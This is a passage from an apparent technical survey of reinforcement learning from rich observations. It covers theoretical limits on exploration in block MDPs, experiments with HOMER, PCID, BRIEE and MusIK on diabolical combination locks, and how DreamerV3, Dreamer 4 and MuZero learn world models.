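| Known dynamics without randomness | yes | A fixed list of actions is optimal |
| Low pushforward coverability (defined below) | yes | Images leave it unchanged |
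| Known dynamics with randomness | no | The tree example |
| Low Bellman rank, meaning that the errors of wrong value estimates follow few patterns | no | The tree example has rank 1 |
| Best values that are linear in known features | no | One feature suffices for the trees |
| A known grouping of states with equal best values | no | Four groups suffice for the trees |
| Linear rewards and transitions with known features | only if the episodes may grow with the number of actions | A one-step example with $N$ actions |
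| A known grouping of states with matching rewards and transitions | open | The trees do not form a few such groups |

Assumptions about values tend not to make learning tractable, though some assumptions about transitions do. Amortila and colleagues explain that an agent needs a good decoder before it can use a pattern in the values, and that it cannot learn one from the pattern alone. In the trees, for example, each state belongs to one of only four groups, according to which of the two turns can still lead to the reward. Knowing the group is enough to choose a turn, but an agent that sees a shifted label instead of the state cannot work out the group.

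Pushforward coverability is the most general of the conditions they showed to be sufficient. For each possible next state, take the highest probability with which any single state and action lead there. The coefficient is the sum of these probabilities, at whichever step it is largest:

$$C_{\text{push}} = \max_h \sum_{s'} \max_{s,a} P_h(s' \mid s, a).$$

In the ten-room building the coefficient is 10, because the robot can stay in any room with certainty by driving at a blank wall. The coefficient cannot exceed the number of states, but it can be much lower. If a floor has a million small cells and each move lands the robot at random on one of the 20,000 cells around its target, no cell has a probability above 1/20,000, so the coefficient is about 50, apart from effects near the walls. In the tree example, some sequence of turns leads to each leaf with certainty, so the coefficient is 1,048,576,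 the number of leaves.

Adding images does not change the coefficient, because an image's probability is the probability of its room multiplied by the probability of the image given that room, and the latter probabilities sum to 1 within each room. Amortila and colleagues proved that polynomially many episodes suffice, measured in $C_{\text{push}}$, the number of actions, the horizon, and the logarithms of the numbers of candidate decoders and latent models, apart from a tiny dependence on the number of states. Their proof relies on GOLF, the slow method also used in the results on continuous states, so it does not show that the computation is feasible.

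They left open whether a weaker condition, such as ordinary coverability, is enough. Ordinary coverability uses the highest probability that any policy can achieve of reaching each state over the whole episode, so it accounts for the random start. For the trees it is 1,024, because a policy can reach a given leaf only in the one episode in 1,024 that starts in that leaf's tree. A lower bound of about $1024/\log 1024$ is compatible with a guarantee that grows with coverability, so the tree example doesn't settle the question.

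### Exploration can take more computing than prediction

A problem can also be hard when there is enough data but no fast algorithm can use it. The guarantees for block MDPs assume an oracle that handles this difficulty. The obvious candidate for the oracle is regression, where the learner sees images with noisy labels whose average depends only on the latent state, and must predict that average for new images. Neural networks often do this well, so if regression were enough, their practical success at prediction would carry over to exploration.

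Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) proved in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that efficient prediction is not enough for efficient exploration, provided that a puzzle called learning parities with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe. The solver must find a secret string of bits from random strings of the same length. Each random string comes with an extra bit, which should be 1 if the string and the secret both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the secret is 1011 and the random string is 0110, they share a 1 only in the third position, so the extra bit should be 1. Simple algebra would quickly recover the secret if the extra bits were all correct, but each is wrong with probability $1/2 - \delta$, which is close to a coin flip when $\delta$ is small. The assumption is that the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any fixed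 power of $1/\delta$.

A two-step example shows how the puzzle separates the two tasks. The latent state is a random bit, the agent chooses a bit, and the next state is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. To reach state 0 reliably, the agent has to read the current state from the image. The image contains a random string and its noisy extra bit, which the environment flips once more if the state is 1. It also contains an encrypted copy of the state, which anyone with the secret can decode.

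A regression learner can use its labels to undo the state-dependent flip. With $\delta = 0.01$ and labels that are right 90% of the time, this leaves an extra bit that is right 50.8% of the time. An exploring agent has no labels, but it can add the bits from an episode's two images, and the unknown state cancels out because the agent knows its own action. The errors in the two images combine, however, so the result is right only 50.02% of the time. Under the assumption, this weaker signal makes the secret much harder to find.

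This example rules out only near-perfect exploration, because random choices reach each state half of the time. The full theorem uses longer episodes, in which random choices rarely reach some states. For any power $C$, it gives a family of block MDPs in which finding a policy cover takes at least $(HAS\log|\Phi|)^C$ times as long as regression on the kind of data the family produces. So no fixed polynomial amount of extra computation is enough to turn a regression program into an exploration program for every block MDP.

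Golowich and colleagues also proved, under a different cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can maximise a given reward in every block MDP, even with access to a regression oracle. In their hard environments, every fixed list of actions leads to the same distribution over latent states, so the agent cannot construct informative labels for the oracle. In the ten-room building, by contrast, always driving towards the next door and always driving at a blank wall lead from room 1 to different rooms, so a learner can train by predicting which of the two produced an image.

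Exploration does reduce to regression in several easier cases, including episodes with a single decision, deterministic latent dynamics, and datasets that already cover every state. Nobody has yet worked out which problems between these cases and the encrypted examples also reduce to regression.

### Comparing two images

In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) identified the supervised-learning problem that exploration in block MDPs requires, which they call two-context regression. The learner receives pairs of images, each pair with a noisy label whose average depends on the latent states of both images, and must predict that average for new pairs. HOMER solves a problem of this kind when it classifies transitions as real or fake, and so does MusIK when it guesses earlier actions.

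Rohatgi and Foster showed that two-context regression is sufficient by extending HOMER into an algorithm that finds a policy cover with no other oracle and no reachability assumption. They showed that it is necessary by turning the regression problem into a small game. The agent sees the first image of a pair and guesses the label $y$ by picking a number $a$ between 0 and 1. The game then moves to the second image with probability $1-(a-y)^2$, and otherwise to a blank screen. A guess of 0.9 leads to the second image 99% of the time if the label is 1 and 19% of the time if it is 0.

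A policy that reaches a particular latent state as often as possible in this game must make good guesses for all pairs whose second image comes from that state. An exploration algorithm returns such a policy for every latent state. Ordinary regression can then learn from the second image which policy's guess to use. Any efficient exploration algorithm can therefore be used to solve two-context regression efficiently, under the mild technical condition that two of the latent states are always plainly visible.

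This narrows the gap with practice in one respect. Training a network on pairs of images is routine, and Rohatgi and Foster note that predictors of this kind are common in reinforcement learning. But like the earlier theorems, this one assumes that the training succeeds.

The problem is easier if the agent can reset the environment. Rohatgi and Foster consider an agent that can return to any observation it has already seen and try another action from there, as a program can when a simulator saves its state. One-image regression is then sufficient. The agent can save an image of room 5, drive north from it thousands of times, and mix the results with those from other saved images and actions. It then trains a predictor of whether a new image came from driving north from the saved one. Since the starting point is fixed, the predictor needs only the new image. Together with the separation that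 Golowich and colleagues proved, this shows that resets reduce computing time, if the puzzle is as hard as they assume. For low-rank MDPs, a wider class that includes block MDPs, Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the matching one-image oracle is not enough even with resets.

### Revealing the latent state during training

A stronger aid is to tell the agent after each training episode which latent states it passed through. The final policy must still work from images alone. In the tree example, a single revealed episode gives both the label and the true number of the tree, and the difference between them is the shift.

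Amortila and colleagues proved that the aid works for every class of latent problems. Their procedure runs in $T$ rounds. In each round it trains a decoder on the states revealed so far, and then runs an algorithm designed for visible states on the decoder's output for $K$ episodes. The expected shortfall from the best value is at most

$$\text{Risk}_\star(K) + \frac{2K}{T}\,\text{Est}(T),$$

where $\text{Risk}_\star(K)$ is the expected shortfall of the same algorithm after $K$ episodes with visible states, and $\text{Est}(T)$ bounds the decoder's total expected number of classification errors. If the candidate set contains the true decoder, $\text{Est}(T)$ is about $H\log|\Phi|$. It hardly grows with $T$, so the second term shrinks as the rounds accumulate.

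In the tree example the agent knows the dynamics, so $K = 1$ and the first term is zero. With 1,024 decoders the second term is about $139/T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,400 episodes. That is more than trying the shifts one by one would take, and far more than the single episode that suffices. With a million decoders, however, the procedure takes about 5,500 episodes, while trying the shifts one by one takes more than 500,000 on average. The procedure needs more episodes when the dynamics are unknown. For a typical algorithm whose shortfall falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, it needs on the order of $H\log|\Phi|/\varepsilon^5$ episodes, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number by 32. Amortila and colleagues prove a second reduction that uses self-prediction instead of revealed states, under further assumptions.

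A simulator can usually supply the latent state, because it computes the state in order to draw the image. Robotics engineers exploit this through privileged expert distillation. They train an expert that reads the simulator's state, and then train a student to imitate it from images. *To Distill or Decide?* compares this method with reinforcement learning directly from the images, in a model where each image is misleading with probability $\delta$ and the student sees the last $L$ observations and actions. When the latent dynamics have no randomness, the student's shortfall is at most of the order of

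$$\delta + 2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}.$$

In a ten-room building where the wheels never slip and one image in a hundred is misleading, the second term is 0.03 for six images but 1.4 for three, which is useless for a value that cannot exceed 1. The first term remains no matter how many images the student sees, because at the start of an episode the student has too little evidence to correct a misleading image.

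Random dynamics can make imitation fail. In the extreme case, the state changes completely at random at every step, so the student cannot use earlier images to infer the current state. If the expert takes a different action in each state, no student can reproduce its behavior, and the mismatch grows in proportion to $\delta H$. Direct reinforcement learning has no expert to match and instead searches for the best policy that the images allow. However, the bounds for both methods grow with the number of possible observations, so they explain the effect of misleading images but not how to learn from rich ones.

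The experiments used simulated walker, dog and humanoid bodies. In one method, DAgger, the student acts and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation. Without added noise, students trained with DAgger did best on all three tasks and learned faster than direct reinforcement learning. When the researchers added random noise to the motors of the dog and the humanoid, the advantage of direct learning over DAgger generally grew with the noise. Direct learning sometimes improved with more images, but it then took longer to train. Students also earned higher rewards by imitating experts trained with more motor noise than the target level, rather than experts trained at that level. The gain was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog. These results come from three tasks with five runs per setting, and they agree with the theory's qualitative prediction but don't test its rates.

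### What a worst case implies for a trained model

The negative theorems apply to sets of environments. In the tree example, every learner does badly for some shift, but for any particular shift, some learner tries it first and succeeds in one episode. The theorem therefore does not imply that a given network will fail on a given task. The difficulty also depends on the label giving no information about the shift. A photograph of a room usually contains many clues to which room it is, and a network may be biased toward decoders that use them.

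Golowich and colleagues make a similar point about computing time. Even ordinary supervised learning with neural networks appears to be intractable in the worst case, yet it often works, so they compared exploration with regression instead of proving that exploration is hard in absolute terms. Their own hard environments are still worst cases in which the images contain encrypted states, unlike images from a camera in a building.

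The features that make these examples hard can also occur in ordinary tasks. A robot facing a row of unlabelled switches, only one of which opens the door, can learn which is right only from the reward, like the agent in the trees. Good performance also does not show that the assumptions of the positive theorems hold. In the locomotion experiments, agents learned to walk from images, but networks trained to predict the state from recent images kept making errors, especially early in the episode. The researchers took this as a sign that perfect decodability may be too strong an assumption there, although imperfect training could also explain the errors.

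The theorems rule out a guarantee that relies only on knowing the latent dynamics and having the right decoder among the candidates. A valid guarantee needs a further condition, such as few latent states, low pushforward coverability or revealed states. Designers who write their own simulator can be sure it has resets and revealed states, but the resulting guarantee covers only the simulator. Low pushforward coverability can hold in the physical world, but checking it requires knowing the true transition probabilities, which the agent was supposed to learn.

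## Experiments with the provable algorithms

HOMER's theorem guarantees a near-optimal policy for the 100-step combination lock after about $5 \times 10^{26}$ episodes. Misra and colleagues wrote a program based on HOMER that solved the lock within ten million episodes. Other researchers have tested programs based on PCID, BRIEE and MusIK on similar locks. In all these tests the agent began with no data and had to explore, so the tests covered exploration as well as learning a decoder.

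### The lock in detail

The usual lock is Misra and colleagues' diabolical combination lock, which has two good states and one bad state at each step. The agent starts in either good state with equal probability. The right action for each good state at each step is chosen at random before training, so a 100-step lock has 200 right actions to learn. The right action leads to either of the next two good states at random, and a single wrong action forfeits the final reward.

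Random play succeeds with probability $10^{-100}$, and memorising a list of actions would not work either. At each step, the two good states need the same action with probability only one in ten, so in a typical lock they need different actions at about 90 of the 100 steps. A fixed list is right at most half the time at each of those steps, so even the best list earns the reward at most once in about $2^{90}$, or $10^{27}$, episodes. The agent has to work out from each observation which good state it is in.

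The lock also contains a trap. When the agent takes a wrong action in a good state, it receives a reward of 0.1 half the time. It can collect this reward only once per episode, so the trap is worth 0.05 on average, compared with 1 for opening the lock. But an agent that has never opened the lock learns from its data that only wrong actions give a reward.

To produce an observation, the environment writes the state and the step number as a list of zeros with two ones. It then adds random noise to each number, pads the list with zeros and mixes all the entries with a fixed matrix. When an episode has 100 steps, the observation is a list of 128 numbers, and no single number identifies the state.

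Because of this noise, the lock is not quite a block MDP, and more noise takes it further from one. Misra and colleagues give the noise's variance as 0.1. At that level, even an ideal decoder would mistake one good state for the other in about 1.3% of observations, and the best possible policy would open a typical 100-step lock only about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues, however, measured how long agents took to earn the full reward of 1 on the same kind of lock, so the programs probably used 0.1 as the standard deviation. That would make the confusion rate less than one in a trillion, and the violation of the decodability assumption would be negligible in practice.

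### PCID against agents that see the state

Du and colleagues tested PCID on an earlier and easier lock with four actions. From each good state, two actions lead on to good states and two lead to the bad one. At the last step, two of the four actions give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, so the best possible average is 0.5. A random agent avoids the bad state for $H$ steps with probability $2^{-H}$, about one in $10^{15}$ for 50 steps. In one variant the actions always work as intended, and in the other a good action leads to the wrong one of the two good states one time in ten. Unlike in the diabolical lock, the agent can choose which good state to head for, so the two good states have different histories and PCID can tell them apart.

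The two competing algorithms had the advantage of seeing the latent state directly. One used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and explored by sometimes acting at random. The other used an optimistic version of Q-learning with a nearly optimal guarantee. Du and colleagues gave each algorithm 100,000 episodes and counted a lock as solved once the running average reward reached 0.25. They ran each setting 25 times and reported the median for the best hyperparameters.

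Ordinary Q-learning could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within the budget, although it had access to the state. PCID, which received only observations, was tested on a version of the lock that meets all of its assumptions, where three bits of the observation encode the state and the rest are coin flips. It needed about five times as many episodes as the optimistic program at every length. The number of episodes grew almost in proportion to the length of the lock, with a fitted exponent of 1.05. The theory predicts much faster growth, particularly since the observations also became longer as the lock did.

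Du and colleagues then deliberately broke the decodability assumption by replacing the coin flips with Gaussian noise, which they also added to the numbers that encode the state. An ideal decoder almost never confuses two given states at a standard deviation of 0.1, but it confuses them in about one observation in 5,000 at 0.2 and about one in 110 at 0.3. With linear decoders, PCID did well at low noise but failed at 0.3 on the 40-step lock with unreliable actions. With small neural networks as decoders, it worked at 0.1 and 0.2 but failed at 0.3 on 30-step locks of both kinds.

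Errors of about 1% may matter this much because PCID uses the states it decodes at one step as training labels for the next, so mistakes can build up along the lock. With neural networks, PCID still almost always earned the final reward at least once within the budget, even where it did not go on to earn it regularly. Du and colleagues suggest that in those cases it either failed to exploit what it had found or needed somewhat more time.

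### HOMER against deep reinforcement learning

Misra and colleagues compared HOMER with A2C and PPO, two standard deep-learning methods that gradually change a neural network's policy to favour actions that led to reward. A2C and PPO explore mainly through randomness in the policy, so the researchers also tested each with a novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations, so adding the prediction error to the reward encourages the agent to visit places it has not seen. Every method had at most ten million episodes, and a lock counted as solved when the policy earned at least half of the best possible value.

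The table shows results for locks with ten actions. It includes two more methods from later experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who reused the published results for HOMER and for PPO with RND.

| Method | How it explores | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|---|
| A2C and PPO | randomness in the policy | 3 steps |
| LSVI-UCB with random features | bonus for unfamiliar combinations of fixed features | 12 steps |
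| A2C and PPO with RND | bonus for unfamiliar observations | 25 steps |
| PCID | policies for reaching each decoded state | none |
| HOMER | policies for reaching each learned label | 100 steps |
| BRIEE | bonus for rarely tried decoded states and actions | 100 steps |

A2C and PPO converged to the trap. Random play would open a six-step lock about ten times in ten million episodes, but those successes were too few for them to learn the solution. RND did much better, opening a 25-step lock that random play would open only once in $10^{25}$ episodes, but it failed at 50 steps.

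PCID failed at every length. It gives the two good states at each step the same label, so its policies must take the same action in both. After three steps at which the right actions differ, such a policy is still in a good state at most one time in eight. Misra and colleagues ran PCID to find out whether separability, which the lock lacks, matters in practice, and in this experiment it did.

HOMER succeeds because it acts at random at only one step per episode. Suppose it already has a policy that reliably reaches the good states at step 40. In each episode it follows either that policy or one that leads to the bad state, with equal probability, and then takes a random action, so about 5% of its episodes end in a good state at step 41. Misra and colleagues collected 10,000 episodes per step, which gives roughly 500 examples of the new good states, enough to learn to recognise and reach them.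 HOMER can then do the same at the next step. Each extra step therefore adds to the number of episodes HOMER needs, whereas it multiplies the number that random play needs.

An agent that explores by varying its whole policy has a harder task. If it has a 95% chance of taking the right action at each step, it is still in a good state after 25 steps in 28% of episodes, but after 100 steps in only 0.6%. Misra and colleagues' visit counts fit this explanation, since the deep-learning agents visited later states less and less often, while HOMER's visits hardly declined along the lock.

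HOMER also recovered the structure of the lock, wrongly merging two states only once over 100 steps. At step 8 it rightly gave both good states the same label, because they happened to have the same correct action and so were interchangeable. HOMER does not plan with the recovered transitions, so an occasional wrong label does not spoil its policies.

The comparison somewhat favored HOMER. Misra and colleagues tuned the weight of the RND bonus on locks of 6, 12 and 25 steps and kept the chosen value for 50 and 100, where RND failed. They also gave HOMER exactly the number of labels the lock requires, two for telling histories apart and three for telling futures apart. HOMER's policies used a separate linear rule for each step, which suits a lock whose correct actions are unrelated from step to step. Better tuning might let the bonus methods solve somewhat longer locks, but they would have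 to solve locks four times as long to match HOMER.

### BRIEE and MusIK

Zhang and colleagues found that BRIEE solved locks of up to 100 steps in fewer episodes than HOMER. They averaged five runs and took HOMER's results from its original paper. According to the two papers, a lock counted as solved when HOMER reached half of the optimal value, but only when BRIEE reached the full reward of 1, which if anything favours HOMER. LSVI-UCB, an algorithm with a guarantee for problems that are linear in known features, solved locks of only up to 12 steps when its features were random functions of the observation. This suggests that learning a decoder, rather than relying on fixed features, was essential to BRIEE's success.

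Zhang and colleagues also tested BRIEE on a lock that is not a block MDP. Each observation gives only a probability for each latent state, and the environment draws the state from those probabilities. HOMER provably fails on this problem, and BRIEE's theorem does not apply because it covers only block MDPs. On a 30-step lock, BRIEE matched the reward of a version of LSVI-UCB that knew the true features, while PPO with RND failed completely. This is the best evidence in these experiments that one of the algorithms can work when its assumptions do not hold. The violation was mild, however, because the problem is still a low-rank MDP, and BRIEE's training objective is written for that wider class.

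A third test had no trap and gave a small reward for every move to another good state, so following the reward was enough to open the lock. PPO does this, but BRIEE reached the best value on a 30-step lock in orders of magnitude fewer episodes. BRIEE was also about twice as fast as on the original lock. HOMER cannot benefit from the small rewards because it does not use the reward until it has finished exploring.

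Mhammedi and colleagues tested MusIK on almost the same lock, except that by their description the trap always gives a reward of 0.1. They report "comparable or superior performance" to HOMER and BRIEE. They did not rerun either program but took its results from Zhang and colleagues, who had taken HOMER's from Misra and colleagues. The comparisons in all three papers therefore rest on a single set of HOMER runs from 2019, and small differences between the methods are weak evidence.

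The algorithms' bounds were a poor guide to how many episodes they needed on this lock. HOMER has the smallest bound but needed more episodes than BRIEE. MusIK, whose bound for a near-optimal policy is by far the largest, did at least about as well as both.

### How the programs differ from the proved algorithms

The programs collected far fewer episodes at each stage than the theorems require. HOMER's proof gives a formula for the number of transitions that its classifier needs at each step. Even if $N$ counts only the three states of one step, the formula requires more than $4 \times 10^{15}$ transitions, but the program used 10,000. In a test on a 20-step lock with unreliable actions, PCID did best with 300 episodes per step, while its theorem requires about $10^{14}$, ignoring constants. The theorems give no bound on the chance of success with such small samples, so the experiments support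 the ideas behind the algorithms but do not confirm the guarantees.

The programs also changed the algorithms themselves:

- PCID used one batch of episodes at each step for three tasks that the theorem gives separate data, and a standard clustering method in place of the one in the proof.
- HOMER's program trained two classifiers instead of one, used a different loss, and made its imposter transitions by shuffling a single batch. It chose actions by predicting their reward instead of solving the policy-optimisation problem in the theorem. Misra and colleagues also found training more stable if they first trained the classifier without forcing it to compress observations into labels.
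- BRIEE's proof builds the functions that expose the decoder's mistakes from the candidate decoders for the next step. The program used a small neural network instead, and its decoders gave each state a weight instead of choosing one.
- MusIK's program built its policies by extending earlier ones, a shortcut that works on locks but can fail in other block MDPs.

HOMER's program took a similar shortcut. It first tried adding one action to an existing policy, and accepted the result only if it reached the target almost every time. Otherwise, it ran the full search. Because the shortcut works on locks, they do not test how the algorithms perform where it fails, and much of the proofs is devoted to that case.

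The theorems also assume an oracle that solves each training problem. PCID with linear decoders comes closest to meeting this assumption, because the exact solution to ordinary least squares can be computed directly. The other programs trained by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to solve their training problems. Misra and colleagues observe that HOMER worked anyway, which is encouraging for small networks and observations of 128 numbers, but a 64-by-64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers.

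### What the locks cannot test

In a lock, the designer of the algorithm knows what form the decoder should take and how many states there are. A linear function can undo the fixed mixing matrix, so the set of linear decoders contains a suitable one and realizability holds by construction. Du and colleagues found that PCID fails if the user sets the number of states too low, although it tolerates a number that is too high. For a robot with a camera, neither the form of the decoder nor the number of states is known in advance.

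The noise in a lock is also unusually convenient because the environment draws it afresh at every step. Du and colleagues point out that the block MDP requires this, while in more general models the irrelevant features can follow their own dynamics. Suppose a shadow creeps across the walls of the ten-room building during an episode. Its current position helps to predict the next one, so in a block MDP the position has to be part of the latent state even though the robot has no use for it. With 50 possible positions, the building would have 500 latent states instead of 10. MusIK's bound for learning a policy cover contains at least the tenth power of that number, so it would grow by a factor of at least $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$. Experiments on a lock with independent noise don't test how the programs would handle such a shadow.

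The deep-learning baselines in these four papers are all policy-gradient methods, with or without a novelty bonus. None of them learns a model of the environment and plans or trains in it, as Dreamer and MuZero do, so the comparisons do not show how well a deep world model would do on a lock. A world model may have difficulty there because it cannot learn to predict the final reward from data that covers only the first few steps. Training in imagination would therefore need a separate way of exploring.

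Misra and colleagues also describe a weakness of encoders that learn by reconstruction, which means compressing an observation and then recreating it. Suppose an observation has ten bits, where the first gives the state and the other nine are coin flips, and the encoder may keep only one bit. One state occurs 80% of the time. If the encoder keeps the state, it has to guess nine coin flips and gets 4.5 bits wrong on average. If it keeps a coin flip and always guesses the common state, it gets 4.2 wrong. Training therefore favours the encoder that discards the state. An encoder with room for all ten bits would avoid the problem, and Misra and colleagues stress that such worst cases do not prove a method ineffective in practice.

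## How Dreamer and MuZero work and what they have achieved

Dreamer and MuZero learn a model of their environment, unlike the deep-learning agents that failed on the combination locks. Dreamer's latent state must hold enough information to reconstruct the image, while MuZero's only has to predict rewards, values and good moves.

### The two-part state of DreamerV3

DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), simultaneously trains a world model, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and an actor that chooses actions.

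The state of the world model has a deterministic part and a sampled part. The deterministic part, $h_t$, is a list of numbers (8,192 of them in the default size) that a recurrent network computes from the previous state and action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The sampled part, $z_t$, comes from the encoder, which combines $h_t$ with the new image $x_t$ and draws from a distribution $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. It consists of several variables, each with 64 possible values. Another network, the dynamics predictor, outputs a distribution $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ for the same variables from $h_t$ alone. The agent uses these predictions in imagination, where there are no images.

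Suppose the robot in the ten-room building is in room 5 and drives towards the door to room 6. The recurrent part $h_t$ can carry forward both the room and the action. Since the wheels slip one time in ten, a good predictor then gives room 6 a probability of 90% and room 5 a probability of 10%. The next image shows which room the robot is in. If the lights go out, the encoder can still use $h_t$, which a block MDP decoder doesn't have.

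From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, further networks predict the reward $r_t$, a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues, and the image itself. The training loss at each step is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, where

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t),\\
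\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p\,]\big),\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)\,]\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line penalises poor predictions of the image, the reward and the end of the episode. The other two lines make the latent state consistent over time. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats what is inside as fixed. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ therefore moves the predictor towards the encoder's output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ moves the encoder, ten times more weakly, towards states that are easier to predict.

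If the encoder gave every image the same code, prediction would be trivial and the code useless. To discourage this, Hafner and colleagues switch off both consistency losses once the divergence falls below 1 nat, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. The clipping has a side effect that the ten-room building makes visible. Suppose that the latent state records only the room, that the encoder always gets it right, and that the predictor gives probability $p$ to a successful move. The average dynamics loss is

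$$0.9\max(1, -\ln p) + 0.1\max(1, -\ln(1-p)).$$

The true value, $p = 0.9$, gives a loss of 1.13. Any $p$ between 0.37 and 0.63 gives exactly 1, the lowest value possible, so perfect training on this loss could produce a model in which the wheels slip half the time. The distortion should matter less when the latent state records many more things, because one nat is then a small part of the total. Even then, a model can minimise the loss without learning the true transition probabilities.

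### Learning to act in imagination

The actor learns entirely from imagined trajectories, and the critic mostly from them. Training starts from states in recorded experience. The world model then runs forward for 15 steps, with the actor choosing the actions and the model supplying the next states and rewards. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm computes a return for each imagined state:

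$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.95,\ \gamma = 0.997.$$

Here $v_t$ is the critic's estimate. At the final imagined step the return equals that estimate, so anything more than 15 steps ahead affects the actor only through the critic. If the return after an imagined action is higher than the critic's estimate, training makes the action more likely, and otherwise less likely. A small term, $3\times10^{-4}$ times the entropy of the policy, rewards random action choices. When the agent acts in the real environment, it samples from the actor and does not look ahead.

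Much of the engineering is meant to let one set of hyperparameters work on every task. Rewards in one game may be a million times larger than in another, so the networks predict $\mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$ instead of $x$, which turns 1 into 0.69 and a million into 13.8. The algorithm also divides returns by their typical range when that range exceeds 1, so that the entropy term has a similar weight in every task.

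On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked different losses from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on image reconstruction and less on reward and value prediction. Misra and colleagues' ten-bit example, in which reconstruction favours encoding coin flips over the state, therefore does not describe what happened on these tasks, where the latent state had far more capacity.

### DreamerV3's scores and the Minecraft diamond

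Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Each run used a single GPU.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Data per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 games | 200 million frames | above MuZero |
| ProcGen | 16 games with random levels | 50 million frames | above tuned specialist agents |
| DMLab | 30 tasks in 3D mazes and rooms | 100 million frames | above agents that used 1 billion |
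| Atari100k | 26 games | 400,000 frames, or two hours of play | above all but one agent, which the comparison omits |
| Control from joint readings | 20 simulated robot tasks | 1 million steps | level with the best |
| Control from images | the same 20 tasks | 1 million steps | above the best earlier agents |
| BSuite | 23 diagnostic environments | set by the suite | above the best earlier agents |
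| Minecraft | 1 | 100 million steps | diamonds in all ten runs |

EfficientZero held the Atari100k record, but Hafner and colleagues left it out of the comparison because it resets levels early, which makes its data more varied.

The most striking result is in Minecraft, where each episode starts in a new random world and lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. To get a diamond, the agent has to collect wood, make tools, mine iron, smelt it and dig deep underground. It earns a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones. In all ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, equal to about 2,800 full-length episodes. None of the comparison agents found any. But *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that at the end of training, the agent obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average return was 9.1, against 7.1 for the best comparison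 agent and roughly 12 for a perfect episode.

The task is also easier to explore than the full game. Breaking a block normally requires holding down a button for hundreds of steps. An untrained policy choosing at random among 25 actions would hold it for 400 steps with probability about $10^{-560}$, so Hafner and colleagues made blocks break within a few steps. Crafting takes a single action instead of a series of mouse movements. The twelve rewards also guide the agent through intermediate steps, much like the small rewards that let PPO open one of Zhang and colleagues' locks. DreamerV3 had to learn long chains of behaviour from pixels, but it did not have to find a distant reward without intermediate ones.

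In Pitfall, an Atari game with treasures far apart and many hazards, DreamerV3 and MuZero both scored 0, which an agent can reach just by avoiding the hazards. Random play scores −229 and an experienced human 6,464.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learns Minecraft from 2,541 hours of video of paid contractors playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions recorded. Dreamer 4 never plays the game during training, so it does not have to explore.

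A tokenizer network first compresses each frame into a set of continuous codes. A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters then learns to predict the next frame's codes by removing noise from a corrupted version, in four passes per frame. After this pretraining, the researchers add outputs for actions and rewards and train the agent to imitate the contractors. Finally, they freeze the transformer and improve the policy by reinforcement learning inside the model, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy. The penalty matters because the world model was trained only on human play, and its predictions are less reliable elsewhere.

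The test used hour-long episodes with ordinary mouse and keyboard control, and a fixed series of prompts specified which item the agent should pursue next. Over 1,000 episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It obtained a diamond in seven episodes (0.7%), so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 1.4%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Dreamer 4's diamond rate is not comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because the controls, the episode length and the source of the data all differ.

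Hafner and colleagues also asked people to play inside the Dreamer 4 model as if it were the game. They could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. The model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

Dreamer 4 learned how actions affect the game almost as well when only 100 of the 2,541 hours came with recorded actions. By one measure of image quality, those 100 hours gave 85% of the benefit of having recorded actions for all 2,541. This result has no counterpart in the theory of block MDPs, where the algorithms with proofs need to see every action.

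### MuZero's model of rewards, values and moves

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It uses three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The representation function $h$ serves as the encoder, turning past observations into a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ outputs a probability for each next action and an estimate of the value.

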